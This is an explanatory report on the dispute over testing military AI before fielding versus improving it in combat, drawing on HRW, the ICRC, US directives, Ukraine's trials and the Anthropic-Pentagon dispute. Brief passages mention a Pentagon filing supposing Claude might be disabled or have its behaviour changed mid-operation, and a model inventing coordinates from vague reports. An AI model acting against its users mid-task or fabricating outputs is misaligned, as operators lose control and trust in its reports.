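# Testing Military AI Before Fielding or Improving It in Combat Use

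## What the dispute is about

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, recommend attacks and, in some weapons, carry out attacks without further human action. Many quickly field such systems, or put them into use in real operations, and then correct them based on what happens in combat. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, objects to part of this practice in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva in June. "Responsible iteration is welcome," the group wrote, but armies may not practise it on real people and objects in combat as "a substitute for establishing a system's behavior" ahead of fielding. Establishing behaviour means testing and analysing how a system performs and fails in its intended conditions.

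Human Rights Watch objects here to an army fielding a system without first finding out how it behaves, and relying on combat to find out. It does not object to changing a system after fielding or learning from its mistakes. The group leaves open how much an army has to know beforehand. It acknowledges in its briefing that simulations and operational tests give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail, so "establishing" cannot mean knowing everything, and it names no error rate or number of trials that would be enough. Elsewhere in the briefing it asks for much more, including a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, but a reader can accept the sentence on iteration without accepting the moratorium.

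### The systems and the rules of targeting

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles over a road and dives on any vehicle its software classifies as a tank. If a soldier had first picked out one particular tank and the drone only steered itself into it, the US military would call the weapon semi-autonomous. This distinction comes from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), under which "any tank of this model" is too general to count as a target that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no internationally agreed definition, and the US one depends on what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is.

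A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for people to decide on. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces reportedly used one, Palantir's Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The line between decision support and an autonomous weapon is disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that software that can select targets and direct drones against them without an operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon. The label affects testing because the US directive covers only weapon systems. The Human Rights Watch briefing deals with decision support and sets autonomous weapons aside for a separate treaty, although the footnote to its sentence on iteration concerns the rush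 to field AI drones in Ukraine. The question of what to learn before fielding applies to both decision support and autonomous weapons.

Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply to an attack, whichever kind of system an army uses. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, gives the example of a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Callahan's example is a command post in a building near a school or clinic. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, for instance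 by using a smaller munition on the command post or holding fire until a second drone has observed the trucks.

In this report, a mistaken strike is an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful target, caused by an error of the system or of people relying on it. An attack on a real command post that kills too many people nearby is a different wrong. Both matter to the dispute, but a test of whether software recognises trucks is relevant only to mistaken strikes.

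### Testing a learned model

Armies use testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to check that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. For example, the specification for software that picks out military trucks in drone video might require it to find nine trucks in ten from a given height. Engineers can check that against footage in which people have already marked every truck. But software that meets this specification can still be useless to a unit that has to tell an army's trucks from a farmer's.

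Engineers do developmental testing during design to find faults. They test the truck-finder against smoke, snow and decoys until it fails, then fix it. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for them, perhaps on a range where an opposing team covers its vehicles with netting and jams the video link. The US directive requires both kinds of testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and calls for confidence that the weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

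Weapons testers are familiar with these issues, but a learned model is harder to predict than a shell or a rule-based program. A tester who has fired a few hundred shells can estimate where the next one will land, because she knows how charge, angle, wind and temperature affect it. Results from a cold day and a hot day give her a fair idea of a mild one. If a rule-based program marks as a target anything hotter than a set temperature, she can read that rule and predict that a burning tractor will set it off. A learned model has no such rule to read. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples, and nobody writes down, or can easily recover, what the model treats as a truck. It may respond to the wheels, or to the muddy tracks that happened to surround the trucks in its training pictures.

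*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, contrasts military AI with aircraft and missiles in terms of determinism. These give predictable outputs for the same inputs, and engineers have spent decades refining ways to measure them. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, are hard to apply to machine learning, so testers rely on simulations and trials. Determinism does not quite capture the difference, since a trained image classifier with fixed parameters will also usually give the same answer for the same picture. Testers struggle to predict its answer to a slightly different picture because they have neither a physical law nor a written rule to predict it from.

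Combat produces many such pictures. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Updating a model can cause a related problem. Engineers who retrain the truck-finder to detect trucks under netting may find that it now misses trucks it used to catch, or marks farm machinery it used to ignore. They cannot tell whether this has happened by reading the lines of code they changed.

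### Four practices that go by the name of iteration

People who praise or condemn "iteration" may mean any of four practices: improving a system in exercises and on ranges, retraining it on recorded combat data, updating a fielded system after each use, and sending an unproven prototype to the front to see whether it works. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*, a policy memo from the University of Pennsylvania, draws part of this distinction, separating "exercise-driven experimentation" from "iterative in-theater updates".

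Testing in exercises can move fast. Britain let the contract for ASGARD, a digital targeting system, in January 2025, and by Human Rights Watch's account a prototype was running in a NATO exercise in Estonia about four months later. ASGARD was meant to cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours or days to minutes, and soldiers could try the prototype where its errors would not kill anyone. CSIS wants the United States to do much more of this and gather combat-relevant knowledge "in environments the United States controls". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 is partly in line with that view. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster but also orders an AI test range and standard TEVV methods, according to a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* (2026).

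Companies can train, retrain and test a model on recorded combat data in an office, without pointing a weapon at anyone. Ritters (2026) reported for Deutsche Welle, in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, that Ukraine opened a portal in March 2026 giving allied governments and defence companies access to more than two million hours of combat drone footage. More than five terabytes of new data arrive every day. However, Human Rights Watch cautions that data from one conflict may be a poor source of testing information for another. Good performance over the fields and tree lines of eastern Ukraine is little evidence that a model will work in a crowded port.

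The phrase "learning from combat" most naturally describes updating a fielded system. For example, if the enemy starts hiding its trucks under netting and the software that detects trucks misses them, the unit sends back the footage and engineers return a new version. Commanders can also change the rules without changing the software, such as by forbidding its use at dusk after it has twice mistaken a tractor for a truck. Militaries are under pressure to make such changes. Goussac and Boulanin report that in Ukraine an operational advantage from AI can vanish within months as the other side finds countermeasures. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a 2025 symposium where lawyers and engineers discussed how the need to alter autonomous weapons rapidly against enemy deception interacts with the duty to review those alterations for legality.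 CSIS writes that Russia keeps reworking its autonomous V2U drone and is "learning from every engagement".

The clearest case of sending prototypes to the front is a scheme called Test in Ukraine. Brave1, a defence technology incubator backed by the Ukrainian government, launched it in July 2025 and invited prototypes of drones, loitering munitions, naval drones, jamming equipment and AI products for trial on the battlefield, according to Euronews' *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine* (2025). A company ships its product and gives some training online, then Ukrainian forces try the product and send back a report, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine invites foreign arms manufacturers to test their weapons*.

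Of the four, only updating fielded systems and trying prototypes at the front expose people to a system while its makers are still learning how it behaves. Those people include nearby civilians and the soldiers who depend on the system. The risk varies with the system's history and function. An updated system has the record of its earlier versions, though that record may not hold for the new one, while a first prototype has no combat record. A jammer that fails mostly endangers its own side, whereas a munition that chooses its own targets can hit the wrong person.

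One programme can also combine several of the practices. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine emerges as global battlefield lab for next generation drone warfare* reports that companies with a permit from Ukraine can have their products evaluated at a proving ground in near-combat conditions. Soldiers with front-line experience recommend changes, some companies receive battlefield data, and some of the current tests take place on the battlefield. "Tested in Ukraine" on a sales brochure could therefore refer to a proving ground or to a live attack. Human Rights Watch's objection applies only when a live attack takes the place of earlier tests.

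### Adding to tests or replacing them

Iteration in use means changing a system, or the rules for using it, based on what happens in real operations. Some people argue that it should add to testing before fielding, and others that it may replace some of that testing. Both groups can truthfully say they believe in continuous testing. Suppose engineers have tested the truck-finder only in summer, and the army wants it in November. One general finishes the winter trials before fielding the system, then has her staff continue to monitor it. Another fields it in November without finishing the trials and uses his units' reports to learn how it performs in snow.

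Hardly anyone disputes that learning from use should supplement testing before fielding. Callahan, who works for the AI company Scale AI, calls a single check before deployment "dangerously insufficient" and wants armies to keep retesting models on new data from operations. He also wants red teams, people whose job is to trick a system into breaking the rules, to find its weaknesses before fielding. The US directive of 2023 requires senior officials to verify, before most autonomous weapons are fielded, that tests have assessed them under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram them quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that turns up later in operations. It also requires further testing of changes made after initial operational testing.

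Under the directive, putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding it, so prototypes used in operations are subject to these requirements too. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. These are the terms of the 2023 text, and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision within 90 days.

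The dispute is over whether improving a system in combat use can replace testing it before fielding, and that replacement can be partial. Goussac and Boulanin say that officials who buy these systems face a dilemma. They can wait until a product demonstrably meets the established safety standards, or look for new measures of performance that suit AI better. New measures need not mean less testing. But an official who accepts a promise of reports from the front instead of the winter trial the old standard required has replaced testing with combat use, which Human Rights Watch's sentence rules out.

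The parties hold three broad positions. Those who would test first, including Human Rights Watch, argue that an armed force must establish how a system behaves before fielding it, however much it learns afterwards. Those who would field early and improve in use argue that delay is the greater danger. The Department of War (2026), as the US government now calls the Department of Defense, took this position in its January AI strategy, in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). Those who favour limited fielding with continuing review would clear a system only for set places, targets, times and tasks, and base each new deployment on the record of the last. The main text for this approach, Kwik's *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI)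 Systems* (2025), aims to reduce civilian harm across successive deployments.

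## The case for establishing behaviour before fielding

Human Rights Watch starts from the law of armed conflict, which requires every attacker, whatever the weapon, to follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. An officer cannot follow these rules without some idea of what her weapon will do. The organisation writes that she must be able to foresee "with sufficient confidence" how it will perform in the circumstances. If she cannot anticipate its effects, she cannot limit them, and the law forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit.

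A learned model has no explicit rule to read, so the evidence for predicting its behaviour has to come from testing and analysing the system, including how its behaviour changes over time and from place to place. If an army skips this work, its lawyers will have too little evidence to review the weapon, and its officers will have too little to decide when to use it.

Suppose a commander sends a truck-hunting drone over a snow-covered valley, although engineers have tested it only in summer. By luck, the valley contains only army trucks, and the drone destroys one. Human Rights Watch's argument implies that she has still done wrong, because she had no grounds for expecting that result. She is much like a soldier who fires through a closed door without knowing who is behind it, even if the only person there is an enemy fighter.

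For the same reason, Human Rights Watch does not accept withdrawal as a sufficient safeguard. If the army grounds the drone after three mistaken strikes, it prevents a fourth, but the officer who ordered the first still lacked the information she needed. Showing that the drone's fifth version makes far fewer mistakes than its first does not help either, because somebody had to order attacks with the first version, and the group judges each attack by what the attacker knew at the time.

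By this argument, an army needs evidence before its first attack with a system. Human Rights Watch warns that data from somebody else's war may mislead. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral humanitarian organisation at the origin of the Geneva Conventions, adds in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025 that training data can lose their value soon after the fighting starts. This is because each side tries to act in ways the other does not expect. Test results must age in the same way, since a trial from last spring is little guide to an enemy that has since changed its vehicles and camouflage. The ICRC therefore asks for repeated testing in addition to the first round.

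### What the Red Cross asks for

The ICRC wants governments to agree a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose workings and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026, first published in October 2025) makes the case for this and describes using a weapon one cannot predict as "tantamount to blind firing". The user has to know what the sensors measure, what pattern sets off a strike, and how darkness, weather or enemy tricks might mislead the system. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs. An officer needs to know whether satellite signals or a laser steer the bomb, because the enemy can defeat satellite guidance with fake signals and laser guidance with smoke.

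In the paper, the ICRC also takes the view that an officer who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it has launched an indiscriminate attack.

The ICRC holds that the user must assess in advance every strike an autonomous weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, because no human reviews the strike again before the weapon fires. This would be practically impossible for a drone free to roam a province for a week, so the ICRC also wants tight limits on targets, area, duration and the number of strikes, and no use where civilians are present. Such limits also make testing easier. In the ICRC's example, a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. A weapon that targets utility trucks taken over by soldiers may well attack civilians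 fleeing in similar trucks. Testers of the submarine weapon therefore have far fewer similar objects to check it against.

For decision-support systems, the ICRC's 2025 submission asks developers to test against enemy deception and realistic civilian behaviour, including how civilians react to events. They should also test whether soldiers trust the system's output when other information contradicts it. Developers should record what their tests did not cover and tell users about these gaps, for instance that a system has run only in simulation. The submission also asks armed forces to limit each system to the tasks and contexts for which it has been rigorously tested and reviewed. Developers should test again if they modify the system, if its intended use changes, or if combat use reveals shortcomings.

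The ICRC has pressed for similar rules in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The negotiators' draft of December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called for testing that includes "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that Human Rights Watch co-founded, was wary of that phrase. A simulation includes only the conditions, such as snow, smoke or tractors, that somebody thought to program. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* of August 2026 urged governments to keep both the newer wording, which covers testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", and the requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable".

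The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September, according to the transcript of a United Nations (2026) meeting. But governments at November's conference agreed only to keep talking. Opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia left it unclear whether any future rules will be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

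### Finding faults while they are cheap

Engineers have their own reasons for testing first. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, a paper by an engineer and a lawyer for Perry World House (Assaad and Dorsey 2025), classes all military weapon systems as safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill people or destroy property. Engineers build such systems in layers and document each one. In planning, they set out the system's purpose and the legal duties that apply to its use. In design, they turn those duties into requirements, such as letting an investigator later reconstruct why the software marked a vehicle. They then build the system and test it against the requirements before they train operators and hand it over. They continue testing it in service, and if something goes wrong, the records help them find the layer where the mistake began.

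A fault is usually easiest to fix at the stage where it arises. Suppose the planners of software that finds militia trucks forgot that farmers in the region drive the same pickups. If a colleague notices while they are still writing requirements, they add a paragraph. Once engineers have trained the model, they need new pictures and another training run. Once the army has fielded it, it has to get a corrected version to units under fire, perhaps over jammed links, and retrain soldiers who are used to the old one. By then, the fault may already have led to a missile strike on a farmer's pickup.

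Commercial software firms often release a product early and correct it with updates. Assaad and Dorsey find this more acceptable where errors do little damage, and they say its spread to military purchasing has led to systems built without the usual engineering discipline. They concede that testing methods need to change for AI and that no dataset could capture every aspect of a battlefield, but they do not think this is a reason to drop the methods.

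The cost argument for testing before fielding is weaker for software than for hardware, because an army can send out a new model much faster than it can replace ten thousand rifles. Some faults will also not appear before combat, however much the army spends on testing. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects wartime updates within hours or days and wonders whether front-line units should have their own qualified testers. But he also thinks it risky to rush systems out for fear of losing to China, because forces will then discover on the battlefield that the systems do not work as intended.

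The same article describes a dogfighting program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, that easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. The agency then tested the program in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off and land the plane. According to Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation led the test pilots to shut the program off. The agency found a problem the simulator had missed, and did so without sending anyone into combat.

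### Testers who do not work for the maker

Human Rights Watch also complains that militaries put AI into use before anyone can test it independently. In the United States, Congress created an office for independent weapons testing in 1983, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, recounts that Congress acted after years of embarrassing failures, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat. It quotes a Marine who reported that, in counts after firefights, as many as half the rifles had failed. He knew of at least two Marines who had died within ten feet of the enemy holding jammed rifles.

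A manufacturer may run developmental tests on its own prototypes, but the law bars it from taking part in operational tests, which use finished weapons from the production line. The results go directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and until they arrive the military may build only a small part of the order, often a tenth. POGO cites a finding by the Pentagon's operational testing office that the XM7, the Army's new rifle, had a low probability of completing one 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure when fitted with its computerised sight. The office can report problems but cannot block a purchase. The Pentagon went ahead with the F-35 fighter despite reports of serious deficiencies, and in May 2025 Secretary Hegseth cut the office's staff by more than half.

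The reason for keeping the maker out of testing is that its engineers know which conditions suit the product and its managers want the contract. With a learned model, whoever picks the test pictures can largely decide the score. If a company leaves out pictures of tractors, for example, the score will not reflect how often the model mistakes tractors for trucks.

The M16 was in one way well suited to learning from use, because the soldiers who carried it suffered from its faults and could complain to their officers. A farmer whose tractor a drone mistakes for a truck has no similar way to report the error. The rifle's history therefore supports testing AI before fielding at least as strongly as it supports testing rifles.

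### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, used the reliability argument against the Pentagon, its own customer. It had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the department then wanted the company to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

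Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026) that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

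The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company sued. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) stated that the company had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and had no confidence that the model would work reliably or safely in that role. Anthropic based its case on the absence of trials rather than on a failed trial and, like Human Rights Watch, put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to use the model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that a group with relevant expertise, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also held that existing AI systems cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Their agreement matters because one can reasonably discount a company's opinion of its product in a use it has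 never tried.

Pentagon officials mostly argued about who should decide. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of technology, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the US military personally. In court, the department argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company felt the military was crossing its red lines (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes the filing). Michael came closer to addressing reliability when he said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to the risk (SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*). None of these replies includes evidence that Claude would be reliable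 in an autonomous weapon.

The department's best example was defence against a nuclear attack. According to a defence official who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States, with only minutes or seconds to decide. The question is fair, since an unreliable defence may be better than none. But a missile is about the easiest target for a supporter of testing first to accept. The ICRC notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervisor. Allowing AI to intercept missiles would give little reason to let it hunt trucks near a village.

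Anthropic shares only part of Human Rights Watch's position. It objected to fully autonomous weapons, but Human Rights Watch also wants evidence of how decision-support systems behave. US forces reportedly used Claude inside the Maven system during the Iran campaign. The Congressional Research Service found no public sign, as of April 2026, that the Pentagon was using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

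In an April filing, Anthropic told an appeals court that the Pentagon can test its models before deployment, but that the company cannot monitor them or shut them down afterwards (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). Engineers who cannot monitor a model can correct its mistakes in use only if the military reports them. An army that plans to field such a model early and improve it later would first have to arrange for those reports.

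### How much evidence is enough

Supporters of testing first, including Human Rights Watch, do not ask an army to rule out every failure before it fields a weapon. No amount of testing could do that, so an army held to that standard would never field anything. The ICRC asks that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and that reviewers judge it in its normal or expected circumstances of use. Callahan would ask for proof that one specific system does its task lawfully in one specific context, instead of asking whether AI in general is trustworthy. An army could meet this demand for a drone that attacks radars in open desert and still not be justified in flying the same drone over a town.

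The objection is stronger against one of the ICRC's demands, that users be able to explain a weapon's effects as well as predict them. If nobody can explain why a model marked a particular truck, a thousand successful trials may not satisfy that demand. The ICRC lists weapons that use machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects, and it is most worried about those that go on learning after launch. A model with fixed parameters might pass, depending on how strictly governments interpret "explain".

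None of these authors defines how much evidence is adequate. Human Rights Watch writes of "sufficient confidence", the ICRC of a "reasonable degree of certainty", and Callahan wants an "extremely high degree of confidence" that a system can tell military targets from civilian vehicles. If truck-finding software marked four out of a thousand pictures of tractors as trucks in its winter trials, a general could not tell from these phrases whether she may field it.

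There are good reasons not to write a single acceptable error rate into the rules. Misidentifying four tractors in a thousand might be tolerable on an empty steppe and terrible at harvest time, when the software will see thousands of tractors a day. The acceptable rate also depends on how the output is used, since an analyst may catch an error that an autonomous drone will not. An army can still set its own limit for a given system and place before the trials begin. Otherwise a general who badly wants the software by November can see the results and decide that four errors are acceptable.

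## The case for fielding early and improving in use

The general who wants her truck-finding software by November may have good reasons not to wait for the winter trials, which would take months. During that time, the enemy would keep changing how it hides its trucks, and her soldiers would keep searching with the tools they already have. If the software finds some of the trucks now, and reports from her units help engineers improve it by January, she may save more lives than she would by waiting.

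### Why an army might not wait

If an enemy changes its camouflage every three months and an army needs a year to test and approve each AI model, every model will be about four changes out of date when it is fielded, however well it did in its trials. Real delays can be this long. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can take twelve to eighteen months to certify a piece of software as secure enough for a government network, while the most advanced AI models change every few months. Kane and Chaudhry also think the Pentagon tests its AI far too little, so their complaint about delay doesn't come from opposition to testing.

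But this delay comes from a cybersecurity check to determine whether the software would put the network at risk. An army can wait a year for this check without anyone testing whether the software can recognize a tractor. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up the security check and keep a separate, independent test of whether a model does what its maker says. The general can therefore object to slow approval and still hold her winter trials.

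Her case is stronger where she cannot get the answer from trials. An enemy at war does things that no test team has thought of. Helsing, a German company that supplies AI drones to Ukraine, is adapting its HX-2 drone to Russian jamming methods that keep changing. It told the German broadcaster DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a basic assessment of how they perform in war (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). If that is right, Helsing would learn little of what it most needs to know from more weeks on a range in Germany.

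Soldiers also notice faults that testers don't look for. The Ukrainian crew that DW followed near Pokrovsk said the HX-2 can identify targets by itself but cannot tell whether a target is already a wreck. A tester who scored the software only on pictures of intact trucks would have missed this. The crew reports problems to Helsing in a support chat. Supporters of testing also value such feedback. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has recommended that the Pentagon revise its policies to require repeated rounds of testing and continuing user input.

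The last argument is that delay also gets people killed. While engineers finish their trials, soldiers keep scouting roads that a drone could watch, and gunners keep using older and perhaps less accurate weapons against trucks. A fair comparison weighs the new system's mistakes against the mistakes and losses from whatever the army would otherwise use. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, applies this reasoning to buying weapons. It argues that when the United States had an uncontested lead in technology, the worst risks were overspending and buying faster than the forces could absorb, but that the worst risk now is falling behind. The article quotes Secretary Hegseth: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

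Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that does not work, and operational risk is the chance that forces fail or die for lack of what they need. Hegseth's trade makes good sense for a truck or a radio, since a bad purchase mostly wastes money. With software that picks targets, a bad purchase can itself cause an operational failure, and some of those harmed will be civilians with no stake in the army's advantage. The Department of War's November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* tells buyers to prefer products that meet needs faster, "even when they do not meet every requirement". The risk of doing so depends heavily on which requirement a product misses. A truck-finding system that fails its requirement for telling trucks from tractors is dangerous, whereas short battery life is only a nuisance.

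### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War turned these arguments into orders in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, a six-page memorandum that Hegseth signed. The memorandum states that "Speed wins" and requires the department to measure how quickly it adopts and updates AI. It also sets up seven "pace-setting projects". One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the department's three million staff. Most readers would accept rapid trial and error much more easily in GenAI.mil than in Agent Network, but the memorandum holds all seven projects to the same standard of "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning".

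In this memorandum, Hegseth ranked the risks of moving slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means how closely a model's behavior matches what people want, so a targeting model that marks tractors as trucks would count as imperfectly aligned. Hegseth does not define the phrase, but elsewhere in the memorandum he complains about ideological "tuning" and companies' restrictions on lawful uses, so he may have had in mind models that refuse requests as much as models that misidentify targets. The Navy has since adopted the same ranking in its own AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy plans to run language models on warships, and an "AI War Council" would approve wartime changes to its deployment rules in advance.

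The memorandum's most specific demand is that the latest frontier models reach forces within 30 days of their public release. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's work on AI, must arrange this with vendors, and the department must treat it as a primary criterion when it buys models. Unless a vendor hands over a model before its release, testers have at most 30 days to find out how it behaves in military work.

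The 30-day rule fits poorly with learning from use. A company releases a new model when it is commercially ready, whether or not soldiers have found anything wrong with the old one. Analysts may have spent months discovering that the old model invents coordinates when a report is vague. The new model may no longer do this, or it may do it with a different kind of report, so the analysts have to start again. Hegseth justifies the rule by saying that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". That may well be true on average, but a targeting cell needs to know how well the new model performs the cell's own task.

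Hegseth also writes that the department must eliminate "blockers", then lists test and evaluation alongside data sharing, contracting and hiring. He surely does not want to eliminate hiring, so he may mean that the department should remove whatever slows its testers down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes test and evaluation sound like one of those policies. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the department's head of research and engineering, can waive any requirement not set by statute.

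The memorandum measures success by "continuous field experimentation". The department is to put AI in soldiers' hands, collect their feedback within days and send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Officials must track each system's use and its effect on the mission, and these figures will largely decide which systems get more money. Hegseth does not ask for a count of mistaken strikes. A unit that uses its truck-finding system every day and destroys many trucks would score well even if it also destroyed several tractors by mistake, unless someone counted the tractors under "mission impact".

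The memorandum does not require anyone to try unproven weapons on real targets. Field experiments can take place on ranges, and one of the seven projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to build better simulations and link them to development and operations. An officer could quickly finish her winter trials and still comply with the whole memorandum.

Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the seven projects and has said nothing about their status. It has still kept up the pressure for speed. At the end of September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to drive the rapid adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team building the command wants it to begin working by October 2027 and plans to propose a commander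 to the president by 7 January. The other milestones she lists concern guidance to the forces, careers in robotics and talks with Congress about new powers.

### What the strategy leaves in force

The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so the laws on independent operational testing still apply. The law of armed conflict also still applies, even to attacks that use new software, because the memorandum calls for models that the department can put to "any lawful use".

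Directive 3000.09, the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, is less secure. It is the department's own policy, and the memorandum neither mentions it nor exempts it from the board's power. Read literally, the memorandum would let the board waive the directive's testing requirements, which the directive's own waiver clause does not cover. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify legislators of such waivers.

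In June, the president ordered a revision of the directive by 3 September (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Tan still described the update as a future event in late July (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026), and the 2023 version appears to be the latest that the department has made public. The president's order requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and requires agencies to test them. Kane and Chaudhry object that it provides no money for this work and does not say which office is responsible.

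Some members of Congress worry about what the update will contain. In a June letter from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), the senator asked how the new version would stop autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also warned that foreign enemies might deliberately trigger accidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". This warning is a good reply to the argument for speed, which tends to leave out what the enemy learns. Fielding a weapon early also gives the enemy an early look at it, and an enemy officer may need only some netting and a heater to be the first to find a fault that a winter trial would have revealed in private.

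The Senate may settle part of the matter. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on military AI, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. The board could not override those rules if they became law, but the department might still fail to carry them out. The defence act for fiscal 2026 required a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, according to LawAI, an institute that studies AI law. It also authorised a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a subcommittee to oversee AI. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed.

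### Proving grounds and combat footage in Ukraine

Ukraine can say more credibly than the United States that it cannot wait, because its army is fighting an invasion now. It has also built more of what an army needs to learn from combat. Much of what Brave1 offered foreign companies at the launch of the country's Test in Ukraine scheme was ordinary operational testing, though press accounts often describe the scheme as one of battlefield trials. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian defence-tech cluster Brave1 presents platform for testing foreign technologies*, reports that a company's engineers can come to a testing ground and adjust the product during the trial, or leave the trial to Brave1's specialists.

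A trial on a testing ground offers much of what supporters of early fielding want. Soldiers who flew drones against the Russian army last month can jam the product the way the Russians jammed their drones, and its maker hears about the faults the same day. Nobody dies if the product attacks the wrong vehicle, so Human Rights Watch would have no reason to object.

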